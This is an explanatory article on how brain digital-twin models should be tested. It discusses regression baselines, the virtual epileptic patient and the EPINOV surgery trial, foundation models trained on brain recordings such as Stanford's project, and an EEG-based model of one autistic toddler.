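Running a twin for longer doesn't make it older. Its fitted parameters describe one day, and nothing in the equations represents proteins accumulating or neurons dying over the years. To forecast a later scan, researchers have to add a rule for how the parameters change, such as the average yearly change in other people with the same diagnosis. A fair test would then go as follows:

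1. Fit the twin to the first scan, using nothing recorded afterwards.
2. Calculate the expected result of a scan two years later, and publish it before anyone analyses that scan.
3. Scan the person again, on the same scanner if possible, and measure how far the prediction was from the result.
4. Compare this error with the error of a simple statistical forecast that uses no brain model.

The simplest baseline predicts that nothing will change. A better one uses the person's age, diagnosis and first scan in an ordinary regression, which accounts for extreme results tending to be less extreme the second time. Suppose a patient scores 2 units above the group average on a measure with an ICC of 0.5. Half of that difference is probably error, so the best guess for a second scan is 1 unit above average, even if the brain stays the same. A twin that predicted a fall of 1 unit would be right without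 capturing anything about the disease. If the regression missed by 0.80 units on average and the twins by 0.78, the twins would have improved the predictions very little.

Testing whether a treatment works as predicted also requires a comparison group, because patients can change without treatment. Suppose researchers use the twins of 200 patients to predict that 60 should benefit from a drug. They could then randomly give half of the 200 the drug and the others a placebo. If the predictions are right, the difference in outcomes between drug and placebo should be larger among the 60 than among the other 140.

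### Planning epilepsy surgery

About a third of people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs, according to *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort* (Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Some can have surgery to remove the tissue where their seizures begin. *An individual data-driven virtual resection model based on epileptic network dynamics* reports that 30–70% of patients can continue to have seizures afterwards, often because surgeons removed too little tissue or misjudged where the seizures started.

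In the most complex epilepsy cases, doctors insert electrodes deep into the brain to record seizures. The electrodes reach only part of the brain, so the source may lie between them. Researchers at Aix-Marseille University developed the virtual epileptic patient (VEP) to help find the source. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* describes how they build a network from the patient's own structural scans and give each region a set of equations, the Epileptor, that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. They then use Bayesian inference to estimate from the recorded seizures how likely each region is to start one. They can also remove a region from the model to see whether the simulated seizures stop.

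*Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy* (Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first evaluation used 187 seizures from 53 past patients. Doctors had also identified about six in ten of the regions the model flagged (a precision of 0.6). But the doctors' judgement is an imperfect standard, since surgery based on it often fails.

Twenty-five of the 53 patients had surgery, and their results provide another check on the model. According to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, the average share of false positives was higher, at about 41%, in patients who still had seizures afterwards. Some of these regions may really have been causing seizures and been left in place by the surgeons, which would support the model. These patients may also have had more complicated epilepsy, which is harder to locate for both surgeons and models.

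*An individual data-driven virtual resection model* tested a different method on 24 children, using magnetic recordings of brain activity between seizures. The model's results matched the outcome of surgery in 19 of them (79%). With so few children, the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 91%. Like the VEP evaluation, this study used data from patients who had already had surgery, so it couldn't show whether a model would have improved the surgeon's plan.

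The EPINOV trial, planned for 356 patients at 11 French centres, is designed to test this. According to trials.co's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), a copy of the trial's registry entry, one group has access to the VEP results and the other doesn't. The main measure of success is whether a patient is free of seizures, without disabling side effects, 12 months later.

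Viktor Jirsa, one of the VEP's developers, told the trade magazine MedicalExpo that the trial had finished enrolling and treating patients and was waiting for the one-year results, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry still lists it as enrolling. No comparison of the two groups appears to have been published. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* describes two cases presented in 2025. In the second, the model indicated that removing less tissue could have been enough to stop the seizures, but this can't be checked because the operation can't be repeated.

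Even a well-run trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. If half of the patients became seizure-free without the model, two groups of 178 would need to differ by about 10 percentage points for a clear result. If only 25 of every 53 patients had surgery, as in the earlier evaluation, the difference among those who had surgery would need to be about 15 points.

Wang and colleagues have since simulated electrical stimulation that triggers seizures, using detailed models of two patients' brains with 20,284 points on the surface. For each patient, they chose one region as the source, simulated the resulting recordings and tested whether their method could find that region. It succeeded in both patients when the stimulation came from electrodes inside the brain. When it came from electrodes on the scalp, the method ranked the correct region first in one patient but only among the second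 candidates in the other. Dollomaja and colleagues also used simulation, creating 30 virtual patients, because nobody knows the true source for certain in real patients. These tests show whether the method can recover a source that researchers chose. Wang and colleagues say that future studies must check the predicted effects of stimulation in real patients.

Epilepsy is an easier problem for such models than dementia. A seizure is a large, distinct event, the electrodes record it inside the brain, and surgeons need to know only where it starts. The result of an operation is clear within about a year. The dementia twins are based only on a resting scan, and they would have to identify which of several slow processes has gone wrong. Success in the epilepsy trial would therefore be weak evidence that the dementia twins can guide treatment.

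### Models trained on large recordings

Other groups want to run virtual experiments on models that learn from recordings, with few or no equations from biology. They use the approach behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text without human supervision (Serre and Pavlick, 2025, *From Prediction to Understanding*). Their brain models learn from scans instead. Researchers call them foundation models because they can be adapted to many tasks.

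Stanford University announced one of the largest such efforts on 2 November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. If each scan in the twin study lasted eight minutes, the scans of all 6,986 people would total about 930 hours. Private donors are funding the Stanford project, and the university won't disclose the amount.

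The project will combine fMRI from an unusually powerful scanner, which shows where activity occurs, with a wearable helmet that measures the brain's magnetic fields to the millisecond. In the first of ten sets of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember them and describe them. When Chan (2026) reported on the project in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. A virtual experiment should show where to perturb a diseased brain to shift it to a healthy state, a question that Daniel Yamins, a team member, raised with Chan.

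The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) promises to test its models on experimental conditions left out of the training, on other groups' data and against simpler models. It also proposes that a model trained on both kinds of recording will show brain activity in finer detail than either kind alone, rivalling the detail recorded by electrodes inside the brain. Researchers could test this in epilepsy patients who already have such electrodes.

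*Noema* (Adeli, 2026), a paper from a member of the Stanford team, describes an early example, a model trained on scans of people looking at images. Researchers can alter the activity of one brain region in the model and simulate how other regions respond. The simulated responses matched the correlations between regions in real scans better than those of a ridge regression, a simple statistical method. However, two regions can be correlated because both follow a third, in which case disturbing one would leave the other unchanged. A match with correlations therefore can't establish that the model predicts the effects of real disturbances. To test that, researchers would have to stimulate a region in a real brain and record how other regions respond.

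*Digital twin brain simulator for real-time consciousness monitoring and virtual intervention* has a related difficulty, because the internal variables it altered in a neural network may not correspond to anything that a drug or an electrode could change. It trained the network on recordings from electrodes on the surface of primates' brains, then altered those variables and tested whether the signals the network generated looked like those of a different state of consciousness.

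Neuroscientists disagree about how much such models will explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault about whether accurate predictions of brain activity lead to an explanation of it, and whether a good explanation has to include the body.

The Transmitter's *Accepting the bitter lesson and embracing the brain's complexity* argues that larger models, more computing power and recordings from many species and situations will uncover the principles of brain function. There is some evidence that the models learn more than their training examples. Weiler reports in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that a model trained on the brain activity of mice watching action films could predict how their neurons would respond to new images. Researchers can also run far more experiments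 on an accurate model than on any animal or volunteer.

Sceptics doubt that accuracy is enough. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that a model with so many parameters may never yield a short explanation like Newton's laws, and may remain only a very good predictor. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) adds that very different models can appear to fit the same data about equally well. The lab's solution is to find and run experiments for which the models make different predictions. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies, so a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what shapes its activity. Scanning a person who is lying still provides little information about that part.

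In medicine, the two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A doctor could use a model that reliably predicted the effect of a treatment even if nobody could explain why it worked. But doctors would first need evidence that the model predicted the effects of interventions correctly, and recordings of undisturbed brains can't provide it. The DMF twins need the same test, and the suggestion about competing models would work well for them. In the example with two regions, the two sets of values gave the same correlation at rest but different ones after the drug, so giving the drug would show which set was wrong.

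### One child in detail

The twin study covers many people in little detail, whereas *A digital twin approach for simultaneous reconstruction of brain anatomy and dynamics* (Fabbrizzi, Amato and colleagues, 2026) models one child in more detail. He was a boy with autism, aged two years and four months, and the model used his own structural scans and a resting EEG.

| | The 6,986 twins | The boy's twin |
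|---|---|---|
| People | 6,986 | 1 |
| Simulated locations | 90 regions | 20,484 points on the cortex |
| Signal to match | Resting fMRI | EEG from 16 usable electrodes |
| Healthy people for comparison | Yes | None |

The researchers calculated how electrical signals spread through 12 types of tissue in the boy's head, and estimated how fast his nerve fibres conduct signals. They then adjusted the model's connections, next the settings that determine its rhythms, and finally finer details. The strength of the simulated rhythms correlated with that of the real ones at 0.92, and simulated functional connectivity correlated with real connectivity at 0.80. For a model with less anatomical detail, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.75.

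Those scores come from the EEG features the researchers tuned the model to match. They also calculated a second measure of connectivity, which they had not used for tuning and which is less affected by electrical signals spreading through the head. The correlation for this measure was 0.53, which is more informative, although it comes from the same recording. A second EEG on another day would have been a stronger test.

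The map of conduction speeds added little to the fit, since replacing it with a single speed hardly changed the result. Many combinations of parameters reproduced the boy's functional connectivity well, but only a few reproduced his rhythms. This suggests that fitting the model to functional connectivity alone, the usual target for fMRI models, would have left his parameters uncertain.

In the best-fitting model, the excitation-inhibition ratio was three times the standard healthy value and the background noise was 100 times the standard. Fabbrizzi and colleagues call both values consistent with current ideas about autism. But the standard values come from the original version of the equations, not from applying the same procedure to healthy toddlers. Young children's brain rhythms are slower than adults', and in this model, how quickly excitation and inhibition fade affects both the rhythms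 and the ratio. A model of a healthy two-year-old might therefore have needed a similar ratio.

The researchers acknowledge that they had only one patient and no control group. Modelling even 20 healthy children of the same age would show whether a threefold ratio is unusual. The digital twin study can make this kind of comparison for adults, but because it uses 90 regional averages, it can't locate a disturbance more precisely than a whole region.
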